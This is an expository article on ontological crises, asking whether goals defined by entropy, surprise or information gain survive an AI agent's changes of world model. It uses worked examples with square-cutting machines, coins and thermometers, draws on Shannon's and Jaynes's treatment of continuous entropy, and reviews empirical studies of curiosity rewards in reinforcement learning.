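# Whether goals defined by information survive changes in an agent's world model

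## What it means for a goal to survive a change of world model

Economists, philosophers and computer scientists often describe a rational agent as having a world model, which it uses to predict the results of its actions, and a goal, by which it ranks those results. The world model, or *ontology*, consists of the states, entities and laws the agent uses to represent and predict its environment. An agent that learns will revise its model, and a deep enough revision can remove the things its goal refers to, so that the goal is no longer well defined. Writers on artificial intelligence call this an *ontological crisis*.

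Goals about information seem to be an exception. An agent may want to learn as much as it can, to compress its observations into the shortest possible record, or to meet as few surprises as possible. It can measure its progress toward any of these goals from its own beliefs and observations, whatever those beliefs are about, so the goals seem to survive a change of model. Testing this requires knowing what kinds of change a model can undergo and what would count as a goal surviving them intact.

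### How an agent uses its model to pursue a goal

Take an agent whose model contains a set $S$ of possible states of the world. For each action $a$ the model gives every state $s$ a probability $P(s \mid a)$, and a *utility function* $U$ gives every state a number that measures how good it is by the agent's lights. The agent scores an action by its expected utility,

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s \in S} P(s \mid a)\,U(s),$$

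and takes the action with the highest score. Suppose that switching on a heater brings a room to 20 degrees with probability 0.9, and that leaving it off does so with probability 0.3. If the agent gives a room at 20 degrees utility 1 and any other room utility 0, the two actions score 0.9 and 0.3, and the agent switches the heater on.

The agent never sees the states themselves. It has only its *percepts*, a percept being what its sensors deliver in one step. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) uses finite models that connect states to percepts. At each time step, the model moves to a new hidden state with a probability that depends on the agent's action and the previous state. It then outputs a symbol, the predicted percept, with a probability that depends only on the new state. The agent can come to prefer one model to another by comparing the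 predicted percepts with the real ones.

De Blanc assumes that the utility function is defined on the model's states, so the goal is an *object-level goal*, meaning a goal about things in the world model, such as atoms, rooms or people. A programmer who writes such a function by hand has to understand the states. This is usually easy if the programmer designed the model, but it may be impossible if the agent learned the model from experience. One could forbid the agent to change its model, but de Blanc observes that this would leave it with little power. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, gives the example of a program that analyses gene sequences, whose programmers word its goal in the same terms as its knowledge of base pairs. They also want the program to read about new discoveries and correct that knowledge, so the terms of the goal are open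 to correction too.

This problem can arise even when nobody expects the agent's first model to last. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes defining utility on a model the agent has yet to learn, using specifications that should match certain objects once the agent has found them. Hibbard concedes that the specifications may match nothing in the learned model, "in which case the agent fails" or keeps searching for a match.

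### The temperature example

De Blanc's central example is an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a set temperature. This goal is easy to state in classical physics, because the agent's utility depends on the temperature, which depends on how the atoms in the region move. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined, are certainly not fundamental, and may not appear at all. Its utility function still takes the motions of atoms as input, but the states in its new model contain no such motions.

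In the formula above, the new model still gives a probability $P(s \mid a)$ for every new state $s$, and its predictions are presumably better than before. But $U$ is defined only on the old states, so the sum cannot be computed. The agent can predict what its sensors will show if it runs the heater, but it cannot tell whether running the heater is a good idea.

Physicists who work with quantum theory still talk about temperature, which they define by how the entropy of a system changes with its energy. So a sensible successor to the old goal may exist despite the crisis, but the old goal does not pick it out. Somebody, or some procedure, has to decide that the new quantity is what the agent was pursuing all along. De Blanc proposes translating the utility function automatically, through an approximate map between the two models' states. He also mentions that defining the goal on percepts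 would avoid the problem, but he finds this unsatisfactory because the builders of an agent care about changes in the environment.

LessWrong's *ontology identification* gives a second example, an agent whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined as carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. If the programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics, carbon atoms will be basic elements of the model, each perhaps represented by the integer 6. When the agent discovers the nucleus, common sense suggests that it should go on caring about carbon and identify it with nuclei of six protons. *Ontology identification* calls this step *utility rebinding* and reports no known general formula for it. Even after this rebinding, the old goal doesn't determine whether a carbon-14 atom, which forms the same bonds but has two extra neutrons, counts towards the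 total, because the question could not arise in the old model.

Pärnpuu gives a human example of the same thing, a devout Christian who stops believing in God and has to rethink a life built on the Ten Commandments. The comparison only partly fits, because "help the poor" is as well defined for an atheist as for a believer. The former believer has lost a reason for doing it. But a goal such as pleasing God has lost its object, which is a crisis in de Blanc's sense. Pärnpuu's plainer example of a goal without an object is a system that has to find the sister of someone who has no sister.

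### Three ways in which a model can change

Some changes in how an agent describes the world are harmless, such as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. One way to separate these from the others is to try to write a rule that maps each state of the new model to the corresponding state of the old one.

If the rule is one-to-one, pairing each new state with exactly one old state and each old state with exactly one new state, the change is a *relabelling*. Renumbering a hotel's rooms is a relabelling, and so is describing squares by their area instead of their side length.

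A *refinement* splits old states into finer ones. Every new state belongs to exactly one old state, but several new states may belong to the same one. For example, someone keeping a weather diary might replace "rain" with "drizzle" and "downpour". An agent can refine its hypotheses in the same way, by dividing one theory into several more specific versions.

The remaining changes are *replacements*, in which the new model has no exact map to the old one. A doctor who gives up the theory of the four humours for the germ theory of disease has replaced a model, because no state of infection corresponds exactly to an excess of black bile.

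Economists who study how people become aware of new possibilities make a related distinction. In Karni and Vierø's framework, as *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) presents it, awareness can grow by refinement, where the agent draws finer distinctions within the same space of states, or by *expansion*, which keeps all the old states but adds some that have no old counterpart. Under the definitions here, expansion is therefore a mild kind of replacement. Karni and Vierø's rule for probabilities, reverse Bayesianism, is that the ratios between the probabilities of old events should stay the same when awareness grows. A diarist who gave rain 0.4 and dry weather 0.6, and who then realises that it might snow, could give snow 0.1, rain 0.36 and dry weather 0.54. The probabilities of rain and dry weather have both fallen, but the odds between them are still two to three.

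The temperature goal can undergo all three changes. Going from Celsius to Fahrenheit is a relabelling. Armstrong's *"Generalised" models* lists the ideal gas laws, models of bouncing atoms and quantum models among physicists' models of a gas. In the gas laws, temperature is one of the variables. In a simple model of bouncing atoms, it follows from the atoms' average energy of motion. Moving from the gas laws to this model is a refinement, because each arrangement of moving atoms has one temperature, which many arrangements share. De Blanc's crisis comes at the next step, the move to quantum models. The line between refinement and replacement is not always sharp. Pärnpuu classes the move from atomic to sub-atomic theory as a change of *granularity*, in which a model becomes more detailed but still describes the same environment. Such a change is a refinement if the finer model assigns each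 of its states to one old state, and a replacement if it does so only roughly.

### Three senses of surviving

"The goal survived" can mean at least three things, and they come apart.

- A goal *stays defined* if its formula still applies in the new model. "Book the cheapest room" still makes sense after a hotel has been rebuilt from the ground up, whereas "book room 12" may not.
- It *keeps its value* if the formula gives the same number as before. The walk to the station is still two kilometres after the town has renamed its streets.
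- It *keeps its ranking* if it orders the available actions as before. Somebody who converts a menu from pounds to euros changes every price, and the cheapest dish is still the cheapest.

A goal that keeps its value for every action also keeps its ranking of the actions, and a goal that keeps either must still be defined. Multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, can change the values but leaves the ranking the same. A goal can also stay defined while both its values and its ranking change.

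An agent wants large squares and follows the instruction "maximise the expected size". Its model describes each square by the length of its side. One action is certain to produce a square of side 2, and another produces a square of side 1 or 2.8 with equal probability. The average side is 2 for the safe action and 1.9 for the gamble, so the agent chooses the safe action. If its model instead describes squares by area, the safe action yields 4 and the gamble yields 1 or 7.84, which averages 4.42, so the agent takes the gamble. Its choice changes even though the world is the same and it has learned nothing new.

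The agent could have kept its choice the same by rewriting its goal along with its description, taking the square root of each area first. This is the normal way to carry an object-level goal through a relabelling, but it requires an exact link between the old description and the new one, which a replacement lacks. An information goal seems to need no rewriting, since its formula mentions only probabilities. The drawback is that the agent then applies the same formula to whatever probabilities the new description supplies.

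Staying defined is also a weak standard in another way. LessWrong's diamond example includes an agent that can only consider universes made of classical atoms. This agent never replaces its model, so its goal never stops applying. But when it sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest hypothesis available to it is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. It will then try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer. Its designers would hardly say that its goal had survived, even though the goal stayed defined throughout. Whether an agent still does what its makers intended is a separate question from all three senses of survival, because answering it means comparing the goal with the makers' wishes.

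### Measuring information with a coin and a die

These information goals all use a few quantities from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. The definitions in this section are for the discrete case, where one can list the possible outcomes.

The *surprise* of an outcome $x$ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, which is the same as

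$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}.$$

Surprise is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A fair coin landing heads carries $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, and any face of a fair die carries $\log_2 6$, or about 2.585 bits. An outcome the agent was certain of carries none.

*Entropy* is the average surprise, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}.$$

The entropy is again 1 bit for the fair coin and 2.585 bits for the fair die, because all the outcomes of each are equally surprising. A loaded coin that lands heads one time in three is less uncertain than a fair one. Heads carries 1.585 bits and tails 0.585, so the entropy, their average weighted by probability, is 0.918 bits.

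Entropy also has a practical meaning as a *code length*. Suppose somebody records a long run of fair die rolls in binary digits. Giving each face its own three-digit word takes 3 digits a roll. Giving two faces two-digit words and the other four three-digit words lowers the average to 2.667, and the words can be chosen so that the record is unambiguous. No lossless code can average less than the entropy, 2.585. Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, explain that encoding several outcomes together as a block approaches this limit. In the ideal code, the length of an outcome's word equals its surprise, so an agent that wants short records of its observations and an agent that wants little surprise have nearly the same goal.

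The *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log_2 \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

In a common reading, which *Three Conjectures on Unexpectedeness* (2023) follows, $P$ is the actual distribution and $Q$ is the model. If the actual coin is the loaded one and the agent's model is a fair coin, the divergence is 0.082 bits. This is also the average number of extra binary digits the agent uses per toss with a code designed for a fair coin, which takes 1 digit where 0.918 would be enough. The order matters, because the divergence is 0.085 bits if the coin is fair and the model is the loaded one.

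*Information gain* is the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{after} \,\|\, \text{before})$ from an agent's beliefs before an observation to its beliefs after it. Somebody rolls a fair die out of the agent's sight, and the agent may ask one question. If it asks whether the number is even, it gains 1 bit whatever the answer, since either answer rules out three of the six equally likely faces. If it asks whether the number is a six, it gains 2.585 bits from a "yes", which has a one in six chance, and 0.263 bits from a "no", so the expected gain is 0.65 bits. An agent with the goal of gaining information therefore asks whether the number is even. The expected information gain is the *mutual information* between the unknown thing and the observation. Information goals usually take this form because an agent has to choose its question before it hears the answer.

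Surprise and information gain are easy to confuse. An agent that thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed expects heads with probability 3/4. If the coin lands tails, the surprise is 2 bits, but the agent gains only 1 bit of information about the coin, because it has learned which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Every further toss brings 1 bit of surprise, but the agent learns nothing more about the coin. An agent that seeks surprise would therefore keep tossing after an agent that seeks information about the coin had stopped.

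None of these formulas refers to coins or dice. Pinkard and Waller state the general principle that information depends only on the probability distribution and not on what the events represent, so coloured marbles, letters of English text and pixels from the Hubble telescope can all be treated alike. The lecture notes *Thinking Quantum* (2018) make the same point with the coin, whose sides can be called heads and tails, 0 and 1, or −1 and +1 without changing the probabilities or, therefore, the information.

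### The argument that information goals survive

An *information goal* is a goal stated as one of these quantities, or a related one, which the agent computes from its own beliefs or observations. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) describes an agent that pursues knowledge and needs no teacher to define its rewards. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* compares such an agent with others that pursue rewards, a fixed goal or correct predictions.

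Part of the appeal is the hope that one formula will serve in every situation. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, come close to saying so. They study *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence what its sensors later register. They ask that a universal measure of motivation be computable from the agent's own sensor values and world models, that it work in essentially the same manner regardless of the agent's body, and that it carry over "at least to some extent" when that body changes. Their concern is with changes of body. The argument under test makes a stronger claim, about changes of model:

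1. An object-level goal refers to entities in a world model, and a better model may drop those entities.
2. An information goal refers only to the agent's own probabilities.
3. Every world model supplies probabilities.
4. So an information goal survives any change of world model.

Premise 1 is about how an object-level goal can fail to survive in the first sense, by no longer being defined. The atoms in the temperature example are a case of this. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes ontological crises in the same way, as cases in which the objects we value turn out not to belong to "better" models of the world.

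Premise 2 supports all three senses, but the second and third only conditionally. If the formula names no entities, the goal stays defined, because a new model cannot drop an entity that the formula refers to. If two descriptions also give the same probabilities to corresponding outcomes, the goal keeps its value and its ranking of actions, because the formula returns the same number for both. This happens when the sides of the coin are renamed.

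Premise 3 supports only the claim that the goal stays defined. Any model that makes predictions must give probabilities to what the agent may observe, so the formula can always be applied. The premise leaves open whether the new model's probabilities will equal the old model's, or will at least rank the agent's actions in the same order.

The conclusion does not specify the sense of "survives." Someone who accepts it in a strong sense might also predict that agents which keep improving their models will end up with information goals, because their other goals fall away. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent's final goals and its level of intelligence are independent of each other. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong credits the thesis to Nick Bostrom.

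## Entropy and surprise: how their values depend on the description

Renaming outcomes that an agent can list, such as the sides of a coin, leaves their entropy unchanged. But lengths, temperatures and positions vary continuously, so any exact value has probability zero. For these, a model uses a *density* $p(x)$, which is probability per unit of $x$. The chance that $x$ falls in a short interval of width $\Delta$ is about $p(x)\Delta$. The density's value therefore depends on the unit. If a square's side is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 2 metres, the density is 1 per metre, or 0.001 per millimetre, and the logarithms of those two numbers differ by almost 10 bits.

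### What a change of variables does to entropy

The entropy formula for a continuous quantity, called *differential entropy*, has an integral where the discrete formula has a sum:

$$h(X) = -\int p(x)\log_2 p(x)\,dx.$$

If $X$ is uniform, meaning equally likely to fall anywhere in an interval of width $w$, its density is $1/w$ and its differential entropy is $\log_2 w$.

Suppose that the agent now describes the same quantity by $Y = f(X)$, where $f$ is smooth and one-to-one. A short interval of width $dx$ around $x$ becomes an interval of width $|f'(x)|\,dx$ around $y = f(x)$. It still holds the same probability, so the new density is $q(y) = p(x)/|f'(x)|$. Putting this into the formula gives

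$$h(f(X)) = -\int q(y)\log_2 q(y)\,dy = -\int p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{|f'(x)|}\,dx = h(X) + E\big[\log_2|f'(X)|\big].$$

The entropy changes by the average logarithm of the stretching factor $|f'|$, taken over the distribution of $X$.

Shannon gave the version for several variables in the last part of *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, published in October 1948. He wrote that discrete entropy measures randomness absolutely, whereas for a continuous quantity "the measurement is relative to the coordinate system." He described the coordinate system as an assumed standard that gives equal weight to small regions of equal volume, so changing the system changes which regions get equal weight.

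A change of units is the mildest case. Going from metres to millimetres multiplies every length by 1,000, which adds $\log_2 1000$, or 9.97 bits, to the entropy of every option and so leaves their ranking unchanged. The sign of an entropy also depends on the units, since a uniform distribution over one unit has zero entropy.

Even this constant can affect behaviour if the agent adds up entropy over time and can decide when to stop. For example, a robot's score at each step might be the entropy of its position, which is always uniform over one metre. If position is measured in kilometres, each step scores −9.97 bits, so the robot does best to stop at once. In millimetres, each step scores +9.97 bits, so it does best to continue as long as it can.

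### Two machines that cut squares

Most relabellings stretch some values more than others, and these can reverse a ranking by entropy. Suppose an agent has to choose between two machines that cut squares, and wants the size of the square to have as much entropy as possible. Machine A's squares have a side length uniform between 1 and 2, and machine B's have a side length uniform between 3 and 3.9. Measured by side length, A has an entropy of $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits and B has $\log_2 0.9 = -0.15$ bits, so the agent chooses A.

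If the agent describes squares by area, then $f(s) = s^2$ and the stretching factor is $2s$. The average of $\log_2 2s$ is 1.56 for A and 2.78 for B, so by area A has 1.56 bits and B has 2.63 bits. The agent therefore chooses B, even though the machines are the same and it has learned nothing about them.

The reversal happens because a difference in side makes a greater difference in area when the square is large. A's squares have areas between 1 and 4, whereas B's run from 9 to 15.21, which is about twice as wide a range. The formula also shows what the agent has gained by switching to area:

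$$h(\text{area}) = h(\text{side}) + E[\log_2(2\,\text{side})].$$

Maximising the entropy of a square's area is equivalent to maximising the entropy of its side length plus a bonus for large squares. That bonus is an ordinary object-level utility, and an agent that records areas pursues it even though nobody wrote it into the goal.

An agent that wants large squares could correct for a change from side lengths to areas by taking square roots. The entropy-seeker has no basis for such a correction, because its goal isn't defined in terms of either sides or areas and so gives it no reason to prefer one result to the other.

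Shannon thought the dependence on coordinates did little harm to communication theory, because the rate at which a channel carries information is a difference between two entropies and both change by the same amount. Both are entropies of the same signal, one with knowledge of another signal and one without. Averaged over everything that might be received, the signal has the same distribution of values in both cases, so a change of coordinates stretches it by the same average amount. The two machines cut different squares, which the change from side to area stretches by different amounts, so the difference between their entropies can change.

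### Splitting an outcome

The discrete formula can also give a different value when the same states are divided more finely, so the dependence on description remains even for an agent that runs on a computer and never handles continuous quantities.

Compare a fair coin with a fair three-sided die. The coin has 1 bit of entropy and the die has $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, so an entropy-seeking agent would rather roll the die. The agent then notices that the ship on the tails side can point north, east, south or west, and it starts to treat these as four outcomes, all equally likely. The heads side carries a plain circle, which looks the same from every direction. The coin now has one outcome with probability 1/2 and four with probability 1/8, and its entropy is

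$$\tfrac12\log_2 2 + 4\cdot\tfrac18\log_2 8 = 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 \text{ bits}.$$

The agent now prefers the coin. It still gives heads and tails the probabilities it gave them before, and the die hasn't changed.

In general, splitting an outcome that has probability $P$ adds $P$ times the entropy of the split, here $\tfrac12 \times 2 = 1$ bit. If the agent had split every outcome of both the coin and the die into four equal cases, each would have gained 2 bits and the die would still have had the higher entropy. Splitting all outcomes evenly therefore preserves the ranking, as a change of units does, while an uneven split can change it, as the move from side to area can.

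The same thing happens with the square machines when the agent uses a digital ruler. Suppose it records sides in steps of 0.1. Machine A has ten equally likely readings and B has nine, so their entropies are 3.32 and 3.17 bits. If it records areas in steps of 0.1 instead, the entropies are about 4.88 and 5.95 bits. Which machine has the higher entropy now depends on the choice of grid instead of the choice of coordinates. Finer steps don't remove this dependence, because each halving of the step adds about 1 bit to both entropies and leaves the gap between them nearly unchanged.

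### The surprise of a single reading

The surprise of one observation depends in the same way on how finely the agent's sensors divide the world. Suppose an agent believes a greenhouse is equally likely to be at any temperature from 15 to 25 degrees. A thermometer that shows whole degrees has ten equally likely readings, each carrying 3.32 bits of surprise. One that shows tenths has a hundred, each carrying 6.64 bits. Each further decimal place adds another 3.32 bits, without limit.

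This dependence matters to an agent that seeks or avoids surprise if its sensors differ from place to place. Suppose the agent also has access to a cold store and believes the store's temperature is uniformly distributed over a range of 2 degrees.

| Where the fine thermometer hangs | Surprise in the greenhouse | Surprise in the cold store |
|---|---|---|
| Cold store | 3.32 bits | 4.32 bits |
| Greenhouse | 6.64 bits | 1 bit |

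An agent that wants to avoid surprise goes to the greenhouse in the first case and to the cold store in the second, even though its beliefs about the two temperatures are the same in both cases.

Defining surprise as $-\log_2 p(x)$, where $p$ is the density itself, removes the dependence on decimal places but brings back the dependence on coordinates. Each of machine A's squares has a surprise of 0 bits when described by side length, but when they are described by area, the smallest has 1 bit and the largest has 2.

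An agent can still use surprise to decide which of two models predicts better. The width of the reading and the stretching factor contribute equally to the surprise that each model assigns to the same reading, so they cancel in the comparison. The dependence on description becomes a problem when the agent tries to maximise or minimise the amount of surprise itself.

### Jaynes's reference measure

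Edwin Jaynes, a physicist at Washington University, thought Shannon had written down the wrong formula for the continuous case. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), he pointed out that a theorem supports the discrete formula, but the integral used for the continuous case "is not the result of any derivation." He instead started from a discrete distribution and took the limit of its entropy as the points grew denser, which is now known as the limiting density of discrete points.

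Place $n$ points along the $x$ axis, closer together in some regions than in others, and let $m(x)$ be the fraction of the points per unit of $x$. Near $x$ the points are $1/(n\,m(x))$ apart, so each of them carries a probability of about $p(x)/(n\,m(x))$. For large $n$, the discrete entropy is then approximately

$$\log_2 n - \int p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}\,dx.$$

The first term grows without limit as $n$ increases, but it is the same for every distribution $p$, so it cannot affect a comparison. Dropping it leaves Jaynes's measure,

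$$H_c = -\int p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}\,dx.$$

Jaynes called $m$ an invariant measure. It is a *reference measure*, a baseline against which the agent measures how spread out $p$ is. When $m$ is a probability distribution, $H_c$ is minus the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)$, so the maximum of $H_c$ is 0, reached when $p = m$.

Relabelling does not change the new measure because $p$ and $m$ are both densities. Describing the quantity by $f(x)$ instead of $x$ divides both by $|f'(x)|$, so the ratio $p/m$ stays the same. Each small interval also keeps the same probability, so the integral is unchanged.

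With the square machines, the agent first has to choose an $m$. It could treat all sides from 0 to 4 as equally probable, or all areas from 0 to 16, which covers the same squares. The last row of the table uses a density proportional to $1/\text{side}$, which gives equal weight to equal ratios. That density doesn't integrate to 1 over all possible sides, so the values in its row include an arbitrary constant, the same for both machines.

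| Reference measure | Machine A | Machine B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over side | −2.00 bits | −2.15 bits | A |
| Uniform over area | −2.44 bits | −1.37 bits | B |
| Proportional to 1/side | −0.56 bits | −1.93 bits | A |

The values in each row are the same whether the agent records sides or areas. Once the agent has chosen a row, relabeling the squares doesn't change its view of the machines. But the formula doesn't determine which row to choose.

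Refinement works similarly. In the coin example, the original entropy of 1 bit corresponds to giving heads and tails equal weight in $m$. If the agent splits tails into four cases and gives each a quarter of the weight of tails, the sum $-\sum p\log_2(p/m)$ is still 1 bit, below the die's 1.58. If the agent instead gives each new case as much weight as heads, the coin's sum rises to 2 bits.

So the repair works as long as the agent keeps dividing the world the same way. It can notice which way the ship points, but it must still count tails as one outcome when it evaluates its goal.

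### Where the reference measure comes from

Jaynes himself asked what determines $m$ when no limiting process suggests one, and noted that the conclusions "will depend on which measure we adopt." He also showed that if somebody knows only that $x$ lies between $a$ and $b$, the distribution that maximises $H_c$ is $m$ itself, restricted to that interval. The reference measure is therefore the distribution that describes complete ignorance of $x$, and it must be specified before an agent's uncertainty can be measured.

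His answer starts from a demand for consistency, that people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities. Two observers want to estimate the rate $\lambda$ at which some random event occurs, and their watches run at different speeds, so that whenever one arrives at a rate $\lambda$ the other arrives at $q\lambda$. If both are completely ignorant of the time scale, they are in the same state of knowledge and must use the same density $f$. Their statements about the one process must also agree, which requires

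$$f(\lambda) = q\,f(q\lambda).$$

For this to hold for every $q$, $f$ must be proportional to $1/\lambda$.

An agent that knows nothing about the scale of its squares can reason about sides in the same way, which gives the last row of the table. A density proportional to 1/side becomes one proportional to 1/area when translated into areas, so an agent that began with areas would have reached the same reference measure. Machine A wins because its largest squares have twice the side of its smallest, while the ratio for B is only 1.3. For this one problem, Jaynes's method determines the reference measure, which the entropy formula leaves open.

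Jaynes stated several limits of this method. It needs a specified set of operations that turn the problem into an equivalent one, and claiming ignorance is not enough to specify them. Fewer operations determine less of the reference measure. If an observer is ignorant of both the location and the scale of a distribution, the measure is fully determined, but ignorance of the scale alone leaves an arbitrary function of the location. The right answer can also depend on small details of what the observer knows. For an unknown probability of success $\theta$, Jaynes derived a density proportional to $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, in place of the uniform one that Bayes and Laplace had used. He accepted that the uniform density is appropriate if one already knows that both success and failure are physically possible.

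Jaynes also held that a continuous variable is only an approximation to an exact discrete theory. The lecture slides *Probability Theory revisited* quote this view and object that arguing from limits makes the result depend on a particular σ-algebra, the collection of events that receive probabilities. An agent's world model includes this collection.

This is how the old ontology gets back in. To know that a change of unit leaves the problem equivalent, an agent has to know that it is dealing with a length, a rate or something else that has a unit. The reference measure also does the work of a utility function, as one can see by splitting the logarithm:

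$$H_c = h(X) + E[\log_2 m(X)].$$

The second term is the expected value of a function defined on states of the world model, and this function plays the same role as $U$ in the expected-utility formula. The agent can carry the function through a relabelling by using an exact map, and through a refinement by deciding how to divide the old weights. The agent can't carry it through a replacement, for the same reason that a utility function defined on the motions of atoms can't be carried into a quantum model.

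According to Jaynes, Josiah Willard Gibbs obtained his distributions around 1900 by maximising entropy over *phase volume*, the volume in the space of positions and momenta in classical mechanics. The distributions gave wrong predictions of heat capacities, and real systems always had lower entropy than predicted. The work of Planck, Einstein, Debye and Bohr explained these errors by showing that energy takes only discrete values. Jaynes describes this as a constraint that Gibbs had not known about. It can also be read as a change of reference measure, from equal volumes of phase space to a count of energy levels. On that reading, the entropy formula stayed defined throughout, but the new measure came from quantum theory, and nobody could have derived it from the formula.

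An agent could try to avoid the choice by measuring entropy over its percepts, since its sensors already divide their input into a finite set of readings. This set stays the same when the world model changes. The baseline is then the grid the sensors' manufacturer chose, as with the thermometers.

### Curiosity rewards computed in different features

Engineers who build curious agents have to make this choice. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A programmer usually supplies the reward, but the agent can also compute an *intrinsic* reward, for example from its own prediction errors. Usually, a neural network first turns each camera image into a list of numbers, called *features*, and the agent computes its surprise or entropy on those rather than on the raw data. Choosing the features means choosing coordinates, and often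 also choosing which details to discard.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) made the first large comparison in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They trained agents in 54 simulated environments, including 48 Atari games, with surprise as the only reward. Surprise at each step was $-\log p$ of the next observation's features under a Gaussian density of fixed width, which in practice amounts to the squared prediction error. They used the game score only to evaluate the agents afterwards.

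Fixing the width of the Gaussian makes this reward more sensitive to the description than the formulas above imply. Suppose one event causes an error of 3 in the first feature and another causes an error of 4 in the second, so the squared errors are 9 and 16. If the network doubles the first feature, the squared errors become 36 and 16, and the agent switches its preference to the first event. With a true density, whose width would double along with the feature, the same change would add 1 bit to the surprise of both events. To fix the units, Burda and colleagues ran a random agent for 10,000 steps in each environment and rescaled the observations by their mean and standard deviation, so the units depended on what the random agent happened to see.

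They tried four kinds of features:

- the raw pixels;
- the output of a network with random weights, which they then froze;
- the output of a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them;
- *inverse-dynamics* features, which a network learns by predicting which action the agent took between one image and the next. Pathak and colleagues had proposed these for curiosity in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), so that the features would encode only what is relevant to the agent's own actions.

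Agents that were curious about pixels did badly everywhere. Agents with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with frozen random features did so in 70%. Inverse-dynamics features beat random features in 55% of the games, so in nearly half of them an agent with the same reward formula did at least as well with untrained features. Burda and colleagues acknowledged that game scores are an indirect measure of what an agent is curious about, but different scores do show that the agents behaved differently.

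Designers of rewards based on state entropy face a similar decision. Such a reward encourages the agent to visit a wide variety of states. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) sets out the usual method, which estimates differential entropy from samples. For $N$ visited states with features $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the estimate is proportional to

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \log\big\|y_i - y_i^{k\text{-NN}}\big\|,$$

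where $y_i^{k\text{-NN}}$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $y_i$. A state scores highly if its neighbours are far away. Features that stretch one region of the world push the states there apart, so the agent receives more reward for visiting it. This is the stretching term of the change-of-variables formula, at work in a learning algorithm.

Several well-known algorithms share this approach but compute the distances in different features. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), who trained a simulated fruit fly on 20 intrinsic rewards, list three in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*: RE3, which uses a network with random weights; Proto-RL, which learns a set of prototypes; and APT.

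In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards using one agent design, DreamerV3, which learns a world model and practises inside it. The reward affects the world model only through the experience it leads the agent to collect. The researchers measured how useful each resulting model was for tasks the agent had not been trained on, including simulated walking, robotic manipulation and Craftax, a game about gathering and crafting.

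Three of the curiosity rewards differ mainly in the features they use. Over nine settings, the mean gain was 17.7% for plain prediction error computed on the world model's internal state, 12.8% for the version with inverse-dynamics features, and 0.8% for C-TeC, which uses features trained to predict future states. For state entropy, an APT-style reward had a mean gain of −1.7% and Proto-RL had 25.8%.

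Of these comparisons, the one between plain prediction error and inverse dynamics has the fewest confounding differences. APT and Proto-RL also differ in how they sample features, so the features alone may not explain the 27.5-point gap. C-TeC also uses a different reward formula. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), Mohamed and colleagues argue that their reward is sensitive to what the agent understands about its environment because it measures likelihood in learned features, and that it would ignore a television showing random noise. This is a reason to want the reward to depend on features, but accepting that dependence means giving up the claim that the reward means the same thing in every model.

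Keller and colleagues also varied how the world model learns. One version reconstructs each observation, another predicts a summary of the next one, and a third matches its internal state to a summary of the current one. When the simulated walker received images, curiosity and state-entropy rewards worked particularly well with the reconstructing model. When it received joint readings, the matching model could do very well. Many entropy rewards that beat random exploration in the control tasks did not help in Craftax. Curiosity with the reconstructing model performed best overall, but the best pairing varied by experiment. The three models differ in some other technical details, so the results reflect whole designs, not just learning methods.

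The effect can be smaller in robotics. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) compares a robot that is curious only about what it sees with one whose reward also accounts for dynamics. With a memory of 16,000 frames, the second robot's model had a 15.3% lower error in predicting images after 10 million simulated steps. On a Franka arm, the errors were 0.000220 and 0.000199 respectively, and a preliminary test on another arm gave a gain of about 3%. Some rewards may also depend less on features than others. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that, in grid worlds where the agent has a partial view in colour, difficulties in learning a representation affected a maximum-entropy bonus less than rival rewards.

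In nearly all these comparisons, different agents had different features. An ontological crisis happens to a single agent, so the closest parallel is an agent whose features keep changing as it learns. Burda and colleagues list stability among the properties that curiosity features should have, because a reward that shifts during training is hard to learn from. The autoencoder and inverse-dynamics features are not stable. *Beyond-Expert Performance* uses a fixed representation for the same reason, so that the distance between two states stays the same throughout training.

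Freezing the features keeps the reward's meaning constant, as forbidding an agent to revise its world model would, and it can have a similar drawback. Burda and colleagues trained agents on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and then moved them to new levels, with curiosity as the only reward throughout. What the agents had learned carried over to a level with the same daytime colours, whether they used frozen random features or learned inverse-dynamics features. It carried over to a night level only for the agents with learned features. This comparison covers one pair of levels in one game, and Burda and colleagues called for tests in many more environments.

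## Information gain: unchanged by relabelling, changed by a richer model

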